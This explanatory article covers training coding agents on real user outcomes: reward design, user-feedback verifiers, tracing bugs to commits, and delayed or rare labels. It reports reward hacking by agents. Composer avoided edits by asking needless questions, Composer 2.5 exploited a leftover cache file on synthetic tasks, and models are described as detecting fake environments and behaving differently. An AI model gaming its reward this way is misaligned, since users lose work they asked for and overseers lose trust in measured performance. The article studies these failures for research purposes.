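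The second failure was subtler. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. The team noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function until the editing rate stabilised.

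Suppose, as a simplification, that an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if she rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with probability $p$ of being kept has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so the model does better by asking whenever $p$ is below one half. Tab's reward has the same structure, with 0 for showing nothing, and it works as intended because a developer loses little when no suggestion appears. But someone who asks an agent for a feature loses a lot when it isn't delivered, and the agent's reward didn't account for that loss.

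When an outcome has no score, the agent usually gets zero reward, which is better than attempting a task where the expected reward is negative. These are the tasks the model is worst at, and the ones the designer most needs in the training data. Without them, the data makes the model look better than it is. Suppose users make 100 requests, and they would keep the agent's edit on 90% of the 70 easy ones and 20% of the 30 hard ones. An agent that attempts every request has 69 edits kept. If it instead asks a question on every hard request, it has 63 of 70 edits kept. The share of edits kept rises from 69% to 90%, but users get six fewer working changes.

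Signals from later in a change's life have many more gaps of this kind. A reward based on bug reports has no data on unreported faults, so it would have missed the payment client's fault for the first five weeks. The designer has to decide what reward to give when there is no data, and the right choice is not always obvious. Cursor could penalise broken tool calls because they are always faults, but a large penalty for asking questions would push an agent to guess what an ambiguous request means.

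### User feedback as a verifier

Cursor's reward depends heavily on what users do, while the Qwen Team used what users write. *The Verification Horizon* treats every reward as the output of a verifier, meaning anything that checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, and judges verifiers by three criteria. Scalability is whether the signal can be produced at the volume training requires, faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects, and robustness is whether it stays reliable when a stronger model optimises against it. The team thinks most existing verifiers meet two of the three.

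| Verifier | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | High | Low: they cover a thin layer of intent | Fairly high |
| Language-model judges | High | High | Low: a stronger model can exploit them |
| Human experts | Low | High | High |
| Users' own feedback | High, given a large user base | Highest | Fairly high, because users judge by actual usefulness |

The team collected its data from the working sessions of senior software engineers at the company. An engineer's next message can show whether they approved of the assistant's previous turn, even if they don't explicitly ask to revert it. Going straight on to a new requirement implies approval, while describing the same requirement again in other words implies rejection.

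A language model labelled each turn as positive, negative or neutral. It had to quote the engineer's message as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. It separately judged whether the engineer's verdict was fair, since people sometimes blame an assistant for doing what they asked. It labelled 535,737 turns from 125,528 sessions. Leaving out the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers rarely praise successful work, but their complaints are clear. The model was highly confident about 81.8% of the negative labels, compared with 18.7% of the neutral ones. Of the complaints, 56.6% concerned errors in execution and 21.1% concerned misunderstood requests.

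Training a reward model on these labels would have been the obvious next step. The team decided against it, because such a model squeezes varied intentions into a fixed approximation that a stronger agent can learn to exploit. Instead the researchers trained the assistant directly on the labelled text. For each span $S$, a stretch of the assistant's output with a single label, they calculated how much more likely the model in training was to write it than a frozen copy from before training:

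$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $y_t$ after everything before it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ is the frozen copy's probability. Training then minimises

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -w_{+}\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S)-z)\big) & \text{if the label is positive} \\ -w_{-}\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(r(S)-z)\big) & \text{if the label is negative} \end{cases}$$

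where $z$ is a running average of $r$, the weights $w_{+}$ and $w_{-}$ set how much each kind of label counts, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model responds. Minimising this makes approved spans more likely and rejected ones less likely. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that flattens at both ends, so a span that has already moved a long way gets little further push. The model learns from neutral text in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token.

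The team compared this method, Span-KTO, with ordinary training on all the text regardless of labels. Span-KTO raised the score from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real projects, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark. It also scored highest on the other three benchmarks, although on one of them it beat a simpler method by only 0.4 points.

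That simpler method kept ordinary training but gave rejected text less weight. A weight of 0.8 raised the average over three benchmarks from 41.8% to 44.4%. Removing the rejected text lowered the average to 37.2%, presumably because a turn that annoyed an engineer can still contain a lot of good work.

None of these benchmarks measures whether the code was easier to work with later. An engineer who saw the retry work and replied with her next requirement would have given the careless payment client the same positive label as a sound version. The experiments are also a weak test of robustness. The sessions already existed when training began, so the model could not try new behaviour and learn which replies it drew. Qwen's researchers describe most current use of user feedback as offline and name online learning as future work. Composer did learn online, and its signal turned out to be exploitable.

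### Whether users are harder to fool than tests

Jackson's team accepts that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any step between the user's action and the reward. But the team argues that hacks are also easier to catch there. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and react when it isn't, so each attempted hack alerts the team to a problem, much as a bug report would.

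The argument is convincing for faults that a user can see. Many tricks that work on synthetic tasks have no equivalent in real work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes one kind of training task for this later model, in which a feature is deleted from a codebase and the model has to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature by working out the format of a leftover cache file. When a developer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted version to recover. A model may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes figure out that its environment is fake.

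People also notice faults that benchmarks don't penalise. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, from Cognition, the company behind Devin, reports that SWE-1.6 learned to think harder and take more turns on difficult benchmark problems, but that Cognition's staff found it overthinking and checking its work too much.

Composer's two failures weaken the argument, though, because users' reactions did not correct the reward in either case. Users who met a deliberately broken tool call presumably got worse service, but the pipeline discarded those cases. Cursor's staff caught the excess of questions by monitoring the editing rate, and they used monitoring tools to find Composer 2.5's tricks on synthetic tasks. In both settings, engineers had to notice the problem and repair the reward by hand. Jackson and colleagues are right that a higher reward means a better model if the reward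 truly captures what users want, but in both failures it did not.

Cursor could only report the failures it found. If a model learned to write code that looks right for an hour and causes trouble in a month, users would keep the edits and complain less, and the A/B test would show an improvement. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, simulated shoppers similarly rated a chatbot more highly as its advice got worse, until the researchers let them see how the purchase turned out. Users are harder to fool than tests about anything they can observe before the editor records their response, but they may be easier to fool about faults that appear later. For example, a careful test can simulate a provider that never answers, which few engineers would try by hand.

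Live training also exposes customers to failed experiments. When a model learns a bad habit in a sandbox, the developer loses some compute, but when Composer learned one in live training, users who asked for an edit got a question instead.

### Feedback on longer background tasks

Cursor expects agents to work for hours in the background, with the user returning only occasionally. Feedback would then be rarer, but Jackson's team expects it to be clearer because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. The team was adapting its training loop to this in March.

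No laboratory appears to have published results since then from training on what users do after long background tasks. Cursor says it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and added written hints at the points where the model went wrong because it is hard to tell from one reward at the end of a very long attempt which step deserved it. Cursor later trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI and weighted the reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), an open framework, comes closer to live training on agent work, since it updates a model while people use it and its experiments include long tasks. But its signal is whatever immediately follows each action, such as the user's reply or a tool's output, so it would miss a consequence that appears weeks later.

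Whether a pull request is merged can be an unclear signal of how well a coding agent did. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) analysed 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents and manually inspected 717. Of the rejected ones, 33.1% had no visible reason for the decision and only 35.7% reflected a clear failure by the agent. A trainer that penalised every rejection would therefore be penalising a clear mistake only about a third of the time. Among the merged pull requests, 15.4% had needed a reviewer to ask the agent for changes or commit changes directly, and a reward for merging would score those the same as the ones merged without such help.

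## Working out which change caused a later outcome

Unlike a merge decision, an outage or a wave of complaints isn't tied to a particular pull request, so someone has to decide which change caused it before a trainer can turn it into a reward. Credit assignment means working out which earlier action caused a later outcome, and by how much. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli and Ferret, 2023) treats it as a learning problem, in which a system must estimate an action's influence on an outcome from limited experience.

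For a coding agent, this problem raises three questions, which the week 9 outage in the payment example illustrates. The first is which of the changes the shop merged over those weeks brought down the checkout. The second is whether the agent's mistake was writing the line that discards the error or failing to read the code that relied on it. The third is what would have happened if the shop had merged a different change.

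Reinforcement learning often uses a shortcut that gives more credit to actions closer in time to the reward. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) points out that this contradicts the idea of a delayed reward. In the payment example, the shortcut would assign the blame to whatever the shop released in week 9.

### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Software teams usually trace bugs backwards from the fix. The standard method comes from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, and takes the name SZZ from their initials. It has four steps:

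1. Find the commit that fixed a reported bug, usually from a bug number in the commit message.
2. List the lines of the old code that the fix changed or deleted.
3. For each of those lines, look up the last commit that touched it. In Git, the most common version-control system, the command for this is "git blame".
4. Drop any commit made after someone reported the bug, unless it was itself a failed attempt at a fix or is a plausible cause of a different bug.

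In the paper's example, a user reports a bug on 3 April 2003, and the fix changes two lines of a file and deletes a third. John last edited one of those lines in February, Kate another in May and Mary the third in June. Only John's edit came before the report, so SZZ attributes the bug to his edit, on a line that divides a number by zero.

SZZ would also handle the simplest version of the payment fault. If an engineer replaces the line that returns an empty result with one that raises the timeout error, the lookup finds the agent's commit.

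To measure how often SZZ is right, researchers need bugs whose cause they already know. Linux kernel developers have provided these since 2013 by naming the commit that introduced the bug when they write the commit message for a fix. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 such fixes. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) used 1,115 fixes from many GitHub projects. In the table, precision is the share of blamed commits that introduced the bug, and recall is the share of bug-introducing commits that the method found.

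| Method | Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 76,046 Linux fixes | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| SZZ, blaming only the most recent candidate | 76,046 Linux fixes | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Original SZZ | 1,115 GitHub fixes | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| SZZ, blaming only the most recent candidate | 1,115 GitHub fixes | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Language model that assesses SZZ's candidates | 200 Linux fixes | 0.65 | 0.64 |
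| Agent that searches the file history | 200 Linux fixes | 0.82 | 0.81 |

These error rates are too high for a reward. On the kernel data, original SZZ finds nothing to trace for about 17.5% of fixes and blames 1.76 commits on average for the rest. For 100 fixes with one culprit each, it would blame about 145 commits, of which about 58 would be culprits. A trainer who penalised every blamed commit would penalise about 87 that didn't cause the bug and miss about 42 that did. The errors may also be biased towards large changes. In the history of the Eclipse editor, the changes that SZZ blamed touched almost three times as many files on average as the others. Large changes probably do contain more faults, but they also have more lines for a later fix to change.

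The first step, identifying bug fixes, also introduces errors. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that half of the commits SZZ identified as bug fixes were not fixes, mostly because of mislabelled reports, and that SZZ missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

The last row of the table comes from *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026). Their agent receives the fix and the history of every file the fix touched, sometimes more than a thousand commits. It picks out short strings from the fix, typically about 21 characters long, and searches the history for them instead of reading every commit. On 100 fixes that developers wrote after the model's training data ended, it found the right commit 87 times, at a cost of about 38 cents per fix.

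Tracing is accurate enough to be useful for training, at least in projects as well documented as the Linux kernel. On bugs from seven Apache projects, precision was 0.70 and recall 0.60. The tracing agent also needs a finished fix to start from. Risse and Böhme leave open whether it could work from a crash report or a monitoring alert, which may be all a team has on the day of an outage.

### Where tracing fails

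Some faults consist of missing code. In the kernel data, 17.47% of fixes only add lines, so SZZ has no old line to trace. Another 7.2% repair a bug that began in a different file. In one case, a commit changed a constant shared by several files, and the developer forgot to convert the units in one of them. Both problems could arise with the payment fault if an engineer leaves the payment client alone and fixes the fault by adding a check for empty results to the checkout code. The fix would then only add lines, and the commit at fault would have changed a different file.

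Agents do better here. For a kernel fix that only added a missing check, Risse and Böhme's agent took the name of the unchecked function from the commit message and found the commit that had introduced it. The agent still fails when the commit that introduced the bug touched none of the files in the fix, which accounted for 4 of its 13 errors. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent tools to search the whole repository, and reports up to four times the recall of the previous best method on such cross-file cases.

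Other bugs appear only when two changes are combined. Suppose one agent makes the shop's stored prices include tax, while another, working in parallel, makes the checkout add tax. Each change passes its own tests, but customers then pay tax twice. An engineer can fix either side, and SZZ will blame the agent that wrote the side she edits. It is hard to tell how common such interactions are. The 2023 kernel study checked a sample of 383 labelled bugs by hand and attributed only about 2% to the effect of other changes. That figure may be too low, because 96.1% of the kernel's fixes name a single commit as the cause, and a developer who has named one may not look for a second.

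A third kind of error occurs in code with several authors, because the last person to edit a line may only have renamed a variable. The 2023 kernel study found 3,115 fixes, 4.1% of the total, for which the culprit was further back in the line's history. Looking up the line a second time found 1,272 of the culprits. Following every line back to its origin would find more, but it would also return every intermediate editor as a suspect.

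Even when a trainer identifies the commit that caused an outcome, Git can list the wrong author for it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models wrote all the code for a computer-checked mathematical proof, yet 1,990 of its 2,778 commits appear in Git under human accounts with no sign of an agent. A trainer who relied on those records would not reward the model for most of its work.

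### From a pull request back to a conversation

A commit is also a larger unit than a trainer needs. Developers often work with an agent over many messages, one pull request can draw on several conversations, and people add their own fixes before merging. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, 2026) tried to trace outcomes back to parts of a conversation. They used records from OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, to train a critic, a model that reads an agent's work log and predicts whether the work will succeed.

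The researchers first split each conversation into segments. A segment begins with a user message and ends when the agent declares itself finished, so a request and a later correction fall into different segments. To find which commits each segment produced, they search the output of the agent's commands for the text Git prints when it creates a commit, then match the commit's identifier against the list in the pull request. They leave a segment unlabeled when the evidence is ambiguous, because a missing label does less harm than a wrong one.

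Each segment can then get two labels. If the project merged the pull request, every linked segment counts as a success. The other label is code survival, measured at the moment of merging:

$$\text{survival}(s) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines of } c \text{ that are in the final merged change}}{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{all lines of } c}$$

$C_s$ is the set of commits that segment $s$ produced, and a commit's lines are those it added or modified. Suppose the shop's agent writes its retry code in two commits of 40 and 20 lines. The developer then asks for an adjustable waiting time, and in a new segment the agent replaces 15 of the 60 lines with 25 new ones. The final change contains the other 45, so the first segment has a survival of 45/60 = 0.75, and the second has 25/25 = 1. If the project merges the pull request, both segments get the same merge label.

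This score is final at the merge, unlike survival in the field studies, so it reflects what the developer rejected while working with the agent but not an outage in week 9. It also drops when a user changes her mind, as in the example.

### Filling in the missing labels

The researchers collected 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations. Only 5,349 of them, about 4%, had a survival label, and 9,750, about 6%, had a merge label. To learn from the rest, they drew up a list of 24 behaviours that a reader can recognise in the log itself:

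- 13 problems with the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action;
- 9 features of the user's next message, such as a correction, a complaint or a request to undo the work;
- 2 technical faults, one with an outside cause and one that the agent caused.

A language model marked these behaviours in every segment without seeing the outcome. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, then learned to predict the behaviours for all segments and the outcome for the few that had one. Learning to recognise the behaviours is meant to make the critic better at judging success.

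The table compares critics in two ways. AUC is the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance level. The last column gives the share of tasks solved when the critic picks one of eight attempts at each task. It covers 148 tasks from SWE-bench Verified on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| Training labels | AUC on real outcomes | Tasks solved by the critic's pick |
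|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests only | 0.48 (merging), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
| Merging | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merging and 24 behaviours | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival and 24 behaviours | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random pick | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Critics trained only on benchmark results could not predict what happened in real projects. Those results showed whether attempts passed tests, and in this data passing tests did not predict whether developers kept the code.

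Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is a better training label than merging, citing AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58. But each critic was tested on the label it was trained on, and survival may be easier to predict. The last column is a fairer test because it compares the two labels on the same tasks. There, survival leads by 6.5 points without the behaviours but by only 1.7 with them. The 0.69 also depends on counting a segment as a success only if every line survived. The AUC was 0.54 when a segment counted as a success if at least half its lines survived, and 0.51 when the critic predicted the exact share.

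The behaviours clearly helped the critic choose between attempts, though they lowered the AUC of the critic trained on merging. Attempts with too little testing succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others on SWE-bench, but in real use the difference was 1 point and indistinguishable from zero. Outcomes decided at the merge barely reflect skipped tests, probably because the faults those tests would have caught have not appeared yet.

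Finally, the team used the labels to choose training examples for a coding model that solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. Training on randomly chosen segments gave 46.2%, training on the segments the critic rated highest gave 47.8%, and training on segments whose code had fully survived gave 50.4%. The critic's choices added six solved tasks out of 500, so the critic is a weak substitute for a real outcome.

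### Which step inside the change

A segment can still contain dozens of actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a setup in which agents took about 64 turns per coding task. Common training methods give every word of such an attempt the same advantage, so one bad command on turn 3 lowers the credit for all the good ones after it.

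One way to be more precise is to ask a language model to find the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this, made up of logs from failed multi-agent tasks. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, ran newer models on it. On logs averaging 9 steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found the faulty step 52% of the time. On logs averaging 29 steps, the best was Opus 4.8, with 39%. Identifying the responsible agent was easier, and Opus 5 did so in 82% of the longer logs.

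Zheng's team also found that small models hold more information than their answers show. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the faulty step in 48% of the short logs, while the model named it in 13%. Accuracy may therefore improve without larger models. For now, a trainer who penalised only the step a model named would usually penalise the wrong one in a long attempt.

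When the faulty step is known, training can correct that step specifically, as Cursor did with written hints when training Composer 2.5. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a short reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and records the model's probabilities with the reminder in place. It then trains the model, without the reminder, towards those probabilities for that turn only. After the outage, a trainer could do the same at the turn where the agent wrote the empty result, with a hint that other code relies on the timeout error.

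When no fault is known, a trainer can compare what happens after different choices at the same step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines this with the usual practice of spreading credit for the outcome over the whole attempt. The method gives the comparison more weight at steps where the model was less certain what to do.

### What a different change would have done

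Finding the commit and the step still doesn't reveal how much difference they made. Zhang defines credit as the gap between what happened and what would have happened after another action:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same starting state},\ \rho\right]$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent took, $a'$ is a reference action, $R$ is the reward that follows, and $\rho$ is the set of rules for what happens afterwards, such as who continues the work, for how long, and how the result is scored. If a trainer can restore the exact starting state and run both actions from it under the same rules, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. The paired experiments with follow-on tasks use this design, with the human-written code as the reference action.

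Zhang proves that records of past work may not show even whether a change helped or hurt. The proof can be adapted to payment clients. Suppose half of all shops have an unreliable payment provider and half a reliable one, but the logs don't record which. Agents add retries at every shop with an unreliable provider and at no others, and no shop has an outage. The retries may have prevented outages at the first group, and would have been harmless at the second. Or they may have made no difference at the first group, but would have caused outages at the second. The logs are identical in both cases, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

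The credit also depends on what the patch is compared with. Suppose the outage counts as −0.5 on the scale of the earlier example, and the sales saved by the retries over the nine weeks count as +0.6. Compared with a patch that retries and also raises the error, the agent's patch gets a credit of −0.5. Compared with leaving the old code alone, it gets 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful for training because the shop had asked for retries and the agent could have written the better patch.

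### Dividing the blame for the outage

Suppose that, in the payment example, a reviewer approved the agent's patch without noticing the discarded error. In week 7, while tidying the payment client, another developer renamed a variable on the line that returns the empty result. In the same commit she deleted an old monitor for slow responses from the provider, because she believed the error log covered the same problem. If she had kept the monitor, staff would have noticed the slowdown early and the damage would have been 0.1. If the patch had been sound, there would have been no outage, with or without the monitor.

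The table divides the cost of 0.5 in four ways. The last row uses the Shapley value, which some methods in Zhang's survey apply to rewards. This method adds the three people's mistakes one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each mistake raises the cost.

| Rule | Agent | Reviewer | Later editor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Last editor blamed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
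| Comparison with a reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

Splitting the blame equally requires only a list of who was involved. The agent would lose the same 0.17 if its patch had been sound and the other two had caused the fault. It could still learn something over many incidents, since careless patches should be involved in more of them, but the signal would be weak.

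A simple line lookup blames the last person to edit the line. Here that is the right person but for the wrong reason, because renaming the variable did no harm and the monitor they deleted was in a different file. The agent gets no penalty, so training would not discourage it from discarding the error.

The comparison with a reference replaces one participant's action at a time with a sensible alternative and leaves the other two unchanged. The agent raises the error, the reviewer spots the problem, or the developer keeps the monitor. The avoided costs add up to 1.4, almost three times the cost of the outage, because any one of the three could have prevented most of it. These amounts can't be used to divide the outage's cost among the three, but the agent's amount is the training signal it needs, because it measures how much better the outcome would have been if the agent alone had acted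 differently. The Shapley value makes the shares add up to the outage's cost, but it reduces the agent's penalty because other people also made mistakes.

The comparison is the hardest of the four to carry out. Someone has to rebuild the shop as it was, swap in the reference patch, apply the later commits and simulate an afternoon with a slow provider. After the outage, the engineers know what to simulate, but they can't be sure that the other developer would have made the same edits on top of different code. One replay also covers only one possible future. If developers would have deleted the monitor in only one future out of five, the expected harm from the agent's mistake is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, about a third of the 0.5 estimated from the actual outage.

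## Rare, late and noisy outcomes

Even if a company could trace every outage, complaint and revert to the change that caused it, training on these records would be hard. Most changes never cause an incident, those that do may take months to do so, and many faults are never recorded.

### How many changes a comparison needs

It is easier to check whether a new version of an agent fails less often than the old one than to train on failures, but even this check can take a lot of data. If the old version fails at rate $p_1$ and the new one at rate $p_2$, the check needs about this many changes from each version:

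$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, which gives 1.96, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power), which gives 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% therefore takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 changes per version. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8%, which is also a fall of one fifth, takes 7.85 × 0.0178 / 0.000004, or about 35,000 changes per version. When failures are rare, detecting a fall of one fifth takes about 350 failures from the old version, however many changes that requires.

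Some of the outcomes that matter most follow fewer than 1% of code changes. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) counted 305 severe incidents among 181,052 changes that one part of Meta made in three months of 2023, a rate of about 0.17%. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) found that about 5% of production commits at Amazon's streaming service led to an incident serious enough for a formal review. Some of that thirtyfold gap probably comes from different definitions of an incident.

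| Outcome | Failure rate | Rate after a fall of one fifth | Changes needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure as common as a coin toss | 50% | 40% | 385 |
| Reverts of human pull requests within 90 days | 11.5% | 9.2% | about 2,750 |
| Incidents at Prime Video | 5% | 4% | about 6,700 |
| A failure in one change per hundred | 1% | 0.8% | about 35,000 |
| Severe incidents in one part of Meta | 0.17% | 0.14% | about 207,000 |

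Errors in the records increase the number of changes needed. If half of all failures go unrecorded and one sound change in a hundred is wrongly recorded as a failure, true failure rates of 1% and 0.8% become recorded rates of 1.49% and 1.39%. The comparison then needs about 232,000 changes per version instead of 35,000.

Training can work even when individual comparisons between attempts are unreliable, because errors due to luck tend to cancel over many updates. But when an outcome is rare, most updates have no difference in outcome to learn from. Even if a trainer could deploy eight attempts at the same task, and one change in a hundred caused an incident, there would be no incidents 92% of the time. In those cases, the model would learn nothing from the task.

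### A change with no bug report yet

The payment client ran for five weeks before a customer complained. A trainer who recorded a success in week 4 would have been wrong, because they knew only that no report had arrived in four weeks. A change with no bug report yet is an incomplete observation, like the lines of code merged shortly before a survival study ended.

Researchers who predict software defects call this wait verification latency. *IRJIT* (2022) describes the usual approach, in which a change counts as defective as soon as someone finds a defect in it, and as clean if a fixed waiting time passes without one. If a defect turns up later, the change is relabeled as defective. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites a study in which discovery took from one day to over 11 years, with medians typically near or below 90 days. That study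 recommended waiting 90 days as a compromise between correct labels and current ones. If the median is 90 days, half of the defects eventually found are still hidden at the deadline, and the changes containing them count as clean.

Online advertisers have the same problem, because someone who clicks an advertisement may buy the product up to a month later. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) handles it with two models. One predicts whether a person will ever buy, and the other predicts how long a buyer takes to do so. Someone who still hasn't bought long after the predicted delay counts as a non-buyer, and if it is too early to tell, the case gets little or no weight.

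For bug reports, let $p$ be the probability that a change will ever receive one, and $s(e)$ the probability that a report which is going to come takes longer than $e$ days. After $e$ days without a report, the probability that one is still on its way is

$$P(\text{report will come} \mid \text{none after } e \text{ days}) = \frac{p\,s(e)}{1-p+p\,s(e)}$$

Suppose 10% of changes eventually receive a bug report, and $s(e)$, the fraction of those reports still to come after time $e$, halves every 90 days. If a change has no report after a week, the probability that it will get one has only dropped from 10% to 9.5%. The probability is 5.3% after 90 days without a report and 0.7% after a year. A week without a report is therefore almost no evidence that a change is sound.

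A trainer can estimate $p$ and the delays together from the logs. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, write out the calculation. Translated to bug reports, the model chooses $p$ and the delay distribution to make the following product as large as possible:

$$\prod_{\text{reported}} p_i\, f(d_i)\ \times \prod_{\text{not reported yet}} \big[\,1-p_i+p_i\,s(e_i)\,\big]$$

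Here $d_i$ is the delay before the report on change $i$, and $f$ is the probability density of the delay. The second product covers changes with no report yet, for which a report may still come or may never come.

Without a correction for the age of the changes, the newest version of an agent nearly always looks best. Suppose two versions are equally good, and 10% of the changes from each will eventually receive a bug report. If the old version's changes are 180 days old and the new version's are 30 days old, 7.5% of the old changes and 2.1% of the new ones have a report so far. Comparing these percentages directly would make it look as if the update had removed almost three quarters of the bugs.

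Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential curve, like the one in this example, but Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real delays often don't. Their model learns the shape of the delay distribution from the data, and it predicted purchases better on a real advertising dataset.

The method suits advertising better than software. In the benchmark data that *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) uses, more than 58.7% of purchases came within a day of the click, so most positive labels arrive quickly. Purchases are also logged, whereas users may never report a bug, so for code the model estimates the chance of a bug report rather than of a bug. The method also assumes that delays stay the same. If a new agent's mistakes took longer to surface than the old agent's, the learned delays would make the new agent look safer than it is.

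### Labels that describe a replaced model

The longer a label takes to become reliable, the more outdated the model it describes. At Cursor's pace of one Composer version every five hours, a label that took 90 days would describe an attempt by a model 432 versions old.

In principle, a trainer can correct for this by weighting each old attempt by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old model. This weight is the product of the same ratio for each token. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% lower than the old model did, the weight is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. After many updates, most old attempts have almost no weight, and a few may dominate the average.

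An old label can still be correct. If returning an empty result after a timeout caused a double charge in spring, the same code would still be a mistake in autumn. A trainer could use such cases as examples of good and bad code, much as Wang and colleagues used code that had survived to the merge. But some of that training would correct mistakes the current model no longer makes, and its new mistakes would not have labels yet.

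The delay also affects any program that learns to predict defects. *KG-Commit* (2026) tests such a predictor on Apache projects and withholds labels for the most recent commits. When commit $j$ arrives, the predictor can use labels only up to commit $j-g-1$, where $g$ is the length of this gap in commits. Without the gap, the predictor would have information that nobody had at the time. *IRJIT* cites earlier work which found that ignoring the delay can make accuracy estimates misleading.

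### Predicting the late outcome from early measurements

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome that it predicts. Medical researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival in cancer trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction and when that prediction can replace the outcome.

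Their method needs two datasets. For a coding agent, the recent one would record which version wrote each change and some early measurements, such as whether anyone had to fix the change within two weeks. The older dataset would contain the same early measurements and the later outcome, such as incidents within a year, and it need not show which agent wrote what. The surrogate index is the average later outcome in the older data for changes with the same early measurements:

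$$\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid S=s\,]$$

where $S$ stands for the early measurements and $Y$ for the later outcome. The estimated effect of the new version is the average of $\mu(S)$ over its changes minus the average over the old version's changes.

Suppose that, in the older data, 4% of changes that needed an early fix went on to cause an incident, compared with 0.5% of the others. If the new version lowers the share needing an early fix from 20% to 10%, the predicted incident rate falls from 1.2% to 0.85%. Detecting that fall by counting incidents would take about 13,000 changes per version, while detecting the drop in early fixes would take about 200. Surrogates such as early fixes therefore help with rarity as well as delay, provided the older data is plentiful.

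The prediction is valid under three conditions, which may hold after adjusting for background characteristics such as the type of project:

- the choice of version is random, or as good as random;
- once the early measurements are known, the version has no further bearing on the later outcome (surrogacy);
- the same early measurements go with the same later outcomes in the old data and the new (comparability).

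Nobody can tell from the two datasets alone whether these conditions hold. Athey and colleagues could check them in a job-training experiment in California because the long-term results already existed. They hid the later employment records of Riverside participants, learned the index from three other locations, and predicted Riverside's results from its first six quarters. The prediction came close to the program's actual effect over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have passed such checks.

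### How training against the predictor breaks it

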